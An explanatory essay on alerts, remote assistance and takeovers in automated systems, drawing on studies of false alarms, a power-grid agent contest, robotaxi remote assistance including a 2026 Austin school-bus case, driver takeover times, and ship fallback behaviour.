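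Better detection would barely help, because even if the software caught every hazard, only 1 alert in 21 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alert rate would have to fall from 2 percent to slightly under 0.1 percent. Yet a supplier could truthfully advertise that this software is right in 98 percent of its checks.

An alert that is usually false may still be worth sending. If a prompt response would prevent a loss of 1,000 units and each interruption causes a loss of 5, the alerts break even when 1 in 200 is real. When 1 in 22 is real, they prevent about nine times the loss they cause. But this calculation assumes that the operator responds to the twenty-second alert as readily as to the first.

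### How people respond to unreliable alerts

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested that assumption in 1995. People working on another task heard alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate the alarms were genuine, so when 25 percent were genuine, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. Most of the others responded to every alarm.

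Matching of this kind can make a more sensitive detector less useful. If operators still matched their response rate to the share of real alerts when only 1 in 22 was real, they would respond to about 5 percent of alerts and deal with only 4 of every 100 hazards. Raising the threshold until the false alert rate is 0.1 percent would lower detection to about 73 percent, if the scores with and without a hazard follow bell curves of equal width. About 42 percent of alerts would then be real, and the same operators would deal with 31 of every 100 hazards, even though the software would miss over five times as many as before. These figures are an illustration, since the experiment did not test alarms that were so rarely genuine.

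Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids in 2007 and found that an aid that was right less than about 70 percent of the time was worse than no aid. Designers should be careful about applying that figure to rare hazards, because hazards are usually made common in laboratory tasks to produce enough data. The imaginary detector above is right 98 percent of the time, but because real hazards are rare, it still gives 21 false alerts for each real one.

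False alerts and misses also affect people differently. Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance*, responding when an alert sounds, from *reliance*, doing other work while it is silent. In a simulated flight task, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) found that automation prone to misses mainly reduced reliance, as people watched the raw readings more closely. Automation prone to false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. Designers who set a low alert threshold to avoid misses therefore risk worsening performance by causing more false alerts.

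Professionals at work may cope better with false alerts. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined records of 495 alerts warning US air traffic controllers that two aircraft might get too close. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent at individual centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored real ones or responded later. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

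The controllers could check an alert against a traffic picture they were already maintaining, which an operator just called away from other work would not have. More than half of the controllers' alerts were also real, so the study provides little evidence about what happens at a rate of 1 in 22.

One remedy is to show how likely the hazard is, instead of either sounding an alert or staying silent. Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested colour-coded and spoken alerts of this kind in 1988. People divided their attention between two tasks better with these alerts, which did not necessarily demand more attention. The drone over the river could mark a doubtful sighting on the map and sound an alert only for a probable swimmer, provided that its likelihood estimates remain reliable in mist.

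### A power-grid contest with a budget for attention

A designer can also limit how many alerts the machine sends and let it choose when to send them. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest based on this idea, organised by researchers from the French grid operator RTE and several other institutions. Entrants wrote software agents to run a simulated transmission network and to warn a human operator when the agents were likely to fail.

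Each agent ran the network in five-minute steps through 24 separate weeks. It could switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations or change the output of power stations. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically, which could overload other lines. The run ended in a blackout once the network failed to meet all demand.

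A budget of points represented the operator's attention. It held at most 3 points and refilled by 1.5 points a day, and each alert used 1 point. An agent with a full budget could send three alerts in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another. The once-a-minute detector described above would use up the whole budget in about two and a half hours, almost certainly on false alerts.

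An alert also had to come at the right time. The organisers chose 35 minutes before a blackout as the ideal, to give an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. They gave no credit for an alert in the last ten minutes, which was too late for such a study, or more than an hour ahead, which was too unspecific. The agent also had to say which of three regions was in trouble. For a valid alert *t* minutes before a blackout, the published formula is

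*S* = 100 × (1 − |35 − *t*| / 25) × *F*

where *F* is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. An alert 20 minutes ahead is 15 minutes from the ideal. Dividing 15 by 25 gives 0.6, so with the right region the score is 100 × 0.4 = 40. With the wrong region it is about 27.

The results Marot and colleagues report do not quite fit this formula, but they do fit a version that squares the fraction. Under that version, the same alert would score 64 with the right region and about 43 with the wrong one. The winning agent warned 20 minutes ahead of one blackout, and its score was 42.7.

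A blackout without a valid alert scored −200, and a week without a blackout scored 100. Alerts counted for 30 percent of the final result and the cost of running the network for the other 70 percent. False alerts carried no direct penalty, so an agent could send ten needless alerts in a week and still score 100 if there was no blackout. They lowered the score only if they used up the alert budget and left the agent unable to send an alert it needed later.

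The contest attracted 100 participants. The two best agents compare as follows:

| | xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alert | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alerts per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alert | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner searched up to four steps ahead for a series of actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alert only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads as they appeared, so it ran short of budget more often. In one week it sent the last alert its budget allowed 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count.

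Even the valid alerts were not very informative. Judging by the scores, eight of the nine named the wrong region, although there were only three to choose from. Marot and colleagues suspect that in two of the weeks the agents timed their last alert well partly by luck, because they had no budget left to send a later one. In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alert, the agent's best attempt came only ten minutes before the blackout. Often the opponent had just disconnected a major line.

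The organisers also tested simple alert rules on two other agents. One did nothing to control the network, and the other simulated possible remedies and applied the best. Both agents had a blackout in all 24 month-long scenarios. A rule that sent an alert whenever a line was out and another was overloaded gave valid warnings of 14 blackouts for the passive agent, but only 10 for the active one. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13.

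The active agent's failures were harder to warn about because the agent handled the easy problems itself. An overload no longer meant that a blackout was coming, and the remaining blackouts had more complicated causes. Anyone who improves a machine without improving its alerts will probably have a similar problem, since the remaining failures will be the hardest to predict with simple rules.

No person received any of these alerts, and the blackout followed whether or not the agent had warned of it. The contest therefore measured how well software can predict its own failure. It could not show whether 35 minutes is enough for an operator to prevent a blackout, or how much time an operator would lose if an alert named the wrong region. The budget is also a crude model of trust. Marot and colleagues expect trust to grow after a relevant warning and shrink after an irrelevant one, but their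 budget falls by 1 point after either.

Later contests did little to fill this gap. The theme of the 2022 and 2023 contests was carbon neutrality, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). A separate 2023 contest in the Paris region did require agents to flag the power lines whose loss they did not expect to handle, which at least gives an operator specific failures to prepare for.

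No published control-room trial appears to have tested such a budget on working grid operators. Based on the air traffic records, a trial should check whether experienced operators are already dealing with a problem when the alert arrives. An alert at that point takes up their attention without giving them new information.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

A query requires an answer from the operator. Robotaxi companies use queries every day in remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. One reply, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

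Waymo's agents see a car only when it sends them a question, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes the sequence in a letter that Markey's office published with Interiano's. When the car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence. Software assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. While it waits, the car keeps driving and trying to resolve the situation itself. The agent's reply takes seconds on average, including transmission, and the car then uses or rejects it. The agent moves on to the next request, usually from a different car.

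McNamara writes that in the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question before the agent answers. The queries therefore resemble alerts with a low threshold, where the designer accepts that most will be unnecessary in order to catch the few that matter. This is reasonable when agents have time to spare, but during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a surge of requests delayed the answers. Unnecessary queries could also lead agents to expect that the car will usually manage without them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so nobody outside the companies can tell how strong that effect is.

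The requests differ in how much the agent decides. For some, the agent supplies a fact, such as whether the cabin is clean. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan. The agent can approve the plan or replace it, for instance with two lane changes around a blockage. An agent may also draw a path around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's published examples, an agent suggested a path, and the car waited before following it because a cyclist was about to cross it.

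The reasons for remote interactions can change quickly as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026. An agent's past experience may therefore be a poor predictor of the next question.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law required traffic both ways to stop. The bus was in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. It was daylight and the weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed, based partly on video.

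An empty Waymo travelling east in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. No crash occurred.

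The car's first action was correct and more cautious than that of the human drivers around it. It moved only after the agent answered, which strongly suggests that the answer let it proceed, but the NTSB has not yet said so. The agency's preliminary account gives no probable cause, and it has published no later findings. The wait is not unusual. When the investigation opened, the self-driving safety specialist Phil Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

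One reason to wait for it is that Waymo's cars had passed school buses before because of a different problem, a software fault. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, it wrongly classified some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and they drove on. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations. The filing does not mention remote assistance.

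Waymo installed a correction in all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case, but the violations evidently continued. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six.

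Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's reports came mainly from cameras on its buses, while Atlanta's depended on people who happened to see a robotaxi pass.

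### What the agent saw and what the question meant

The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what was on the agent's screen. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a still image or choppy video could make the bus's lights appear off. The stop arms should have remained visible, unless the picture was too small or something blocked the view. The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. For example, retraining the agent would not help if the picture was poor.

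The wording may have contributed too. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. A car that has already identified a school bus should not treat the first meaning as permission to go. It would be safer to ask separately whether the red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, with "I can't tell" among the possible answers. In its account, the NTSB does not say whether the agent had that option.

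A car can also combine an agent's answer with what its own sensors have detected. Suppose its software estimates a 90 percent chance that the bus's signals are active, or odds of 9 to 1, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. Agents would then answer "No" for 2 percent of buses with active signals and 98 percent of buses with inactive ones, so a "No" multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.98. The odds fall to about 0.18 to 1, which still leaves a 16 percent chance that the signals are active and children may be boarding.

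If wrongly passing the bus counts as 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of driving on now is about 155 units. Asking a second agent might add 15 units, 5 for the interruption and 10 for ten more seconds of waiting. A second "No" would reduce the chance of active signals to about 0.4 percent and the expected harm of driving on to about 4 units. If the car had started with a 50 percent chance that the signals were active, the first "No" would have reduced it to 2 percent, and a second question would hardly be worth asking.

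The car should ask a second time when an answer contradicts something it was fairly confident about and acting on that answer could do serious harm. It doesn't need to ask again when the answer makes it more cautious. If the Austin car had been uncertain that the signals were active and the agent had wrongly said "Yes", the mistake would have held up some traffic for perhaps a minute.

The second answer helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first answer's errors. Two agents looking at the same poor image will tend to make the same mistake. The car could send the second agent a different camera view or a few more seconds of video, and it should not show that agent the first one's answer. Near a school bus, an even simpler option is to stay where it is until the stop arms fold in or the bus leaves. The drone over the river cannot wait while a swimmer is in trouble.

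### Whether cars reject unsafe advice

The companies say an agent's mistake should not matter much, because the vehicle makes the final decision. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility, Motional and Nuro make similar claims. Christopher Nalevanko of Zoox makes the strongest claim, writing that a Zoox robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla describes limits on remote commands, such as a low maximum speed and checks on the connection, but does not promise outright that its cars will refuse bad advice.

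The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey attributes the assurance to all seven companies and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on it. The office asks why the car followed unsafe guidance, whether the agent held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so the longer delays on Waymo's overseas connections cannot explain the error. The bus's stop arms were still out when the car passed, so the answer was wrong when the car acted on it, regardless of any connection delay.

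The senator's challenge is fair. McNamara writes that Waymo's cars can refuse any guidance they deem unsafe. He says they are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but he doesn't say this about other guidance. The difference matters because a car can check a suggested path against its sensors, which will detect a cyclist or a parked van in the way. An answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the car requested it to settle something its software was uncertain about. If the car accepts an answer that the signals are off, it will treat the road past the bus as both clear and legal.

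Waymo's cars may therefore be very good at avoiding collisions and still act on a false statement about a traffic signal. Waymo noted in its recall filing that the cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing school buses. That reduces the danger, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child whom neither a driver nor a sensor has seen may run out from behind the bus.

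One case cannot show how often this happens. An outsider would need to know how many factual questions the cars send, how many answers are wrong and how many of those wrong answers the cars act on. Motional reports no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, while Waymo declined to give Markey details of such incidents, citing confidentiality. McNamara writes that Waymo checks in every software release that its cars reject unsafe paths as designed. He does not say whether those checks include giving a stopped car a wrong answer about a school bus to see whether it moves.

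## Taking over control in time, and what the machine does if nobody does

A handover works only if the time available is longer than the time the person needs to take control. A robotaxi that has stopped for a school bus can wait for a second answer, but when a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a closed lane, the person it alerts has to be driving before it reaches the closure.

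Suppose the closure is 400 metres ahead when the car asks its driver to take over. The car would reach it in about 14 seconds. Stopping takes 64 metres with hard braking, so the driver has about 12 seconds to start braking. Gentle braking takes 129 metres, which leaves just under 10 seconds. In the handover inequality, each second of waiting counts as a small loss, but here waiting may do no harm for the first 12 seconds, after which one more second may cause a crash.

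### Why hands come before understanding

A driver who is reading has to notice the request to take over, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. These steps overlap. The driver can start reaching for the wheel at the beep, because that movement is the same whether the hazard is a stopped lorry or a missing lane marking. Understanding the situation takes longer, because the driver may need to look ahead, check a mirror and judge how fast a van in the next lane is gaining, and can't start any of this until they look up from the page.

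Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because this part of the response is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way.

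Those thresholds detect movement, though, so a startled driver who swerves will pass them as easily as one who has checked the mirror. Published takeover times show when people began to drive, but they may well have taken longer to understand the situation ahead.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. That standard deviation measures variation among the averages, so it understates how much individual drivers differed.

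Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence of what makes people slower or faster:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
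| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit. Drivers with a longer budget took longer to take over, so takeover time partly reflects how quickly people think they need to act. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, though they could surely have done it faster. An average of two seconds in an emergency may include many hasty reactions. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse how well people drove afterwards.

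Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Participants knew they were in an experiment and could expect something to happen. A person whose car has driven itself faultlessly for six months has much less reason to expect a request. Participants took over one second faster the second time, which suggests that expecting a request matters.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured how long drivers took to clear a hazard after their first input. In a simulator, 38 drivers took over when either a pedestrian walked into the road or a crashed car blocked a lane. Before the request to take over, they had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory exercise by ear. They needed about 15 seconds to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear the crash. Neither the conversation nor the memory exercise made a significant difference,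 although the data do not rule out an effect of about two seconds.

Zhang and colleagues likewise found that holding a device slows people more than being mentally occupied does. The difference between the hazards is harder to interpret. Braking to a stop for a pedestrian takes longer than steering round a wreck, so the longer time need not mean worse driving. Drivers also appear to have encountered the pedestrian first, which would have given them some practice before they reached the wreck. Still, both figures are several times the average takeover time, so a designer who allows time only for the driver's first movement leaves out most of the manoeuvre.

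Evidence from real roads is consistent with this. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, who were supposed to be watching the road throughout. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, and measured danger by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

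The drivers probably intervened because the gap was shrinking, and it kept shrinking until the brakes had slowed the car enough, so this does not show that taking over made them less safe. In about two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the automation disengaged. A car that stops all assistance at the first touch of the pedal would therefore do so while the danger is still growing.

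### Why the slowest drivers matter most

If drivers were given only the average takeover time, a large share of them would not take over in time. Takeover times are skewed, with many people a little faster than average and a few much slower. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the car gives drivers 3 seconds to take over, about 41 percent would be late. If it gives them 10 seconds, about 0.27 percent would be late.

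If the drivers are holding tablets, the average might rise to 5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation tends to rise with the average (correlation 0.82). If it rises in proportion, to 2.5 seconds, about 1 driver in 23 would be late with the same 10-second budget. That is sixteen times as many late drivers as before, although the average rose by only two seconds. An experiment with 20 participants could easily miss this increase, because it might not include a single late driver.

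Liang and colleagues found that a longer time budget helps only up to a point. If a request comes long before anything visible happens, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer.

That seems sensible for a driver using a tablet as the car approaches road works, where the car can issue the takeover request earlier. It doesn't help when the car detects a hazard only five seconds away. The buffer also has to cover prediction errors, which will probably be largest for unusual drivers, such as one who has fallen ill.

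### Ten seconds in a car

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads. The United Nations adopted it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130.

The regulation uses the term "transition demand" for a request that the driver take over. For an event the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unforeseen event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It may begin to stop immediately if the car or its automation has a severe failure.

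During the stop, the car normally stays in its lane with its hazard lights on and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres an hour, it would travel about 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking. That is about 524 metres in total, compared with about 200 metres at 60 kilometres an hour. The amendment therefore made it much more important for the car to detect or predict problems far ahead. If something appears within the total distance, the car has to brake or steer by itself to avoid a collision.

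Gil and colleagues' design also gave the driver ten seconds. Ten seconds is tolerable under Regulation 157 because the car keeps driving during that time, then stops if the driver hasn't taken over. In the example above, the 1 driver in 23 who is late ends up stationary on a motorway, which is dangerous, but the car has not driven into the road works with nobody in control.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. These signs can reveal that a driver has fallen asleep but, like Uber's cabin camera, they cannot show whether a driver who is awake understands what is happening on the road.

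### Half an hour in a reactor, and a factor of ten in a refinery

Germany's nuclear standard KTA 3501, which applied to its power reactors until the last one closed in 2023, required automatic protection to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without any manual action. The crew could intervene sooner, but the safety case could not depend on it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a more flexible approach to manual actions that back up digital protection systems. The plant's owner calculates the time available from the physics of the accident. The owner then estimates the time required by adding up how long each step takes, and checks the estimate with real crews in a simulator or a walk-through. If the margin between the two times is small, for example less than 30 minutes, the Commission's staff examine the case more closely.

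In the German rule, the half-hour is how long the machine must operate without the crew's help, while in the American guidance it is the spare time left after the crew has finished the job. An action that takes 10 minutes and must be finished within 25 would fail the German rule if the plant needed it in the first half-hour. It could pass under the American guidance, but its 15-minute margin would get extra scrutiny.

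Engineers at chemical plants and refineries limit how reliable they assume an operator to be. They estimate how often an accident would happen and then count the layers of protection against it. An alarm together with the operator's response can count as one layer. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, engineers must assume that a layer that relies on the ordinary control system fails at least one time in ten. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, advises against claiming better than one failure in a hundred for any operator action, even with a specially designed alarm.

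For example, a tank might overflow once in ten years without an alarm, and once in a hundred years with an ordinary alarm and an operator. If the company wants no more than one overflow in ten thousand years, it needs equipment that works without the operator, such as an independent switch that closes the inlet valve, to cut the rate by another factor of 100.

The alarm should get this credit only if the operator has time to act on it. If the level rises a centimetre a minute and the alarm sounds 30 centimetres below the rim, the operator has half an hour. An alarm 5 centimetres below the rim leaves only five minutes, so it should get no credit if shutting the valve means putting on protective clothing and walking across the site. An alarm should also get no credit if it relies on the same faulty level gauge that caused the tank to overfill.

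Car regulators have no equivalent limit. Regulation 157 specifies how much time the driver must get to take over, but gives no figure for how often the driver will fail to respond. This is defensible as long as the car can stop safely by itself, because the driver's main role is then to avoid an awkward stop.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, making the speed readings unreliable, and the autopilot and automatic throttle switched themselves off. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

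The co-pilot who was flying said almost immediately that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up. The jet climbed, lost speed and stalled, all within about a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

By the measures used in the car studies, this was a very fast takeover. The co-pilot at the controls was making large inputs within seconds, but neither he nor the other co-pilot worked out what the jet was doing. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it on the recording.

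At first, the pilots only needed to hold the nose angle and engine power about where they had been. That would have kept the jet flying while the ice cleared, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But the automation had handed over control without notice, at night, in turbulence, with several alarms at once. It had also switched the flight controls to a mode with less protection against stalling.

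The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the jet was falling with its nose high, and the displays were very hard to reconcile. When the measured speed dropped low enough, the software treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

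The BEA found that, for high altitude, the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The design still depended on them to recognise the fault and recall the procedure within seconds. Boeing later made a similar assumption about 737 MAX pilots.

More time would probably have helped, although the captain had almost three minutes and did not work out the problem either. The sensors that measured the jet's angle to the horizon were still working, so software could in principle have held the last steady angle and engine power for a minute and told the crew why. That would have kept the aircraft stable while they thought. An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its fallback has to be a safe way to keep flying.

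### Reaching a minimal risk condition

To reach a minimal risk condition, a car first has to determine which of its systems still work. If it has lost one of several cameras, it may be able to drive to the next exit. If it can no longer see the lane beside it, crossing to the shoulder may be more dangerous than stopping where it is. If its main brakes or steering have failed, it needs a backup set with a separate power supply to stop in a straight line. Then it has to signal, slow to a stop, stay there and send someone its location.

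Robotaxi companies use the same fallback when a remote agent doesn't answer. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional told the senator in its letter that a car stays in its minimal risk condition if nobody can help it remotely, and that the company may send people to it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without the guidance it has just failed to receive. That assumption is worth testing, since a car may have asked for help because parked vans and cones left it nowhere to pull over. The companies can correctly answer that the car can still stop in its lane, but how good a fallback that is depends on the lane.

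A stopped car is a nuisance on a quiet street, but in the fast lane of a motorway, just beyond a bend, it is a hazard that other drivers have a few seconds to avoid. A car should not stop on a railway crossing or beside a fire, and one that stops in a tunnel may block fire engines.

Moving out of the way can also do harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and its software misidentified the collision as one, so it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month so that they would stay still after such a collision.

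The robotaxi was in a better state before it moved again. A fallback that designers choose in advance relies on the machine's assessment of the situation, which is more likely than usual to be wrong after a failure or a crash. This is a reason to make the fallback as simple as possible and to have the car check for a person underneath or beside it before it moves again.

### Moving a stopped car from a distance

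Some companies let a remote operator move a car that has stopped in a bad place. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a tool for moving a stopped car from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla lets operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and never faster than 10 miles an hour.

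The speeds are low partly because of the delay on the link. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long their delays were, and the average one-way delays reported ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500, and Zoox reported a worst case of 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Tesla's omission matters most because it is the only one of the seven that permits remote driving.

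A remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago, and each correction takes more time to reach the car. Motional, which does not drive its cars remotely, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 in the other direction. With those delays, a car would travel 1.7 metres at 10 miles an hour, or 11 metres at 65, before even an instant reaction could take effect. The driver also tends to correct an error that the previous correction has already fixed, and so steers too far. Delayed forces made the early remote arms unstable in a similar way. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous.

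When a remote operator only gives advice, the delay on the link is a small part of the total response time. Waymo reports a median delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. A complete answer takes seconds, so the extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference to a car that is still driving itself.

A better measure for advice is the age of the picture the agent based it on, including the agent's thinking time. Even with a perfect link, a cyclist can enter a suggested path in three seconds. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands, which addresses this problem if the company sets a sensible expiry time. No company has published such a limit, and Markey's office found no research or federal standard that identifies what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

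### A ship that acts while it waits

Ships usually move slowly, but their operators also need longer to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments with automated inland vessels in which takeovers could take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. A survey about conventional merchant ships put the response time on the order of minutes, partly because the officer may have to walk to the controls.

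Christensen and colleagues designed their system around a 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships. Under the draft, a ship that leaves the conditions it can handle must enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator. The operator must be able to take control immediately, and the ship must not change its voyage plan without approval. A ship that stops next to a burning boat is not safe, even though stopping would satisfy much of what the draft requires.

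Their system has the ship act cautiously until the operator takes over. When an alert comes, software finds the water in the camera image and draws at most 15 short, straight paths that keep clear of everything else. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, then picks one numbered path or the option to stay in place. The ship follows a chosen path at one knot and stays in place if the model gives no valid answer.

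The model can use the meaning of what is in view. For example, a diver's flag on a buoy means that people may be underwater nearby, but ordinary collision-avoidance software treats it as a small obstacle.

The researchers tried various models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs. At least 11 people judged the possible paths for each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60 percent of them approved it. The best model, taking the majority of three answers, compared with two simple rules as follows:

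| Rule for choosing | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than the rules, but the test had only 40 scenes, so the margins of error overlap. The model still made an unacceptable choice in 13 of the scenes. Models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path through it, but their descriptions were worst where they were most needed. The bottom quarter for understanding included 64 percent of the answers about diver's flags, compared with 1 percent of the answers about fires.

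In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The gain is modest, and in the first ten seconds the model's choices also brought the vessel slightly closer to the fire.

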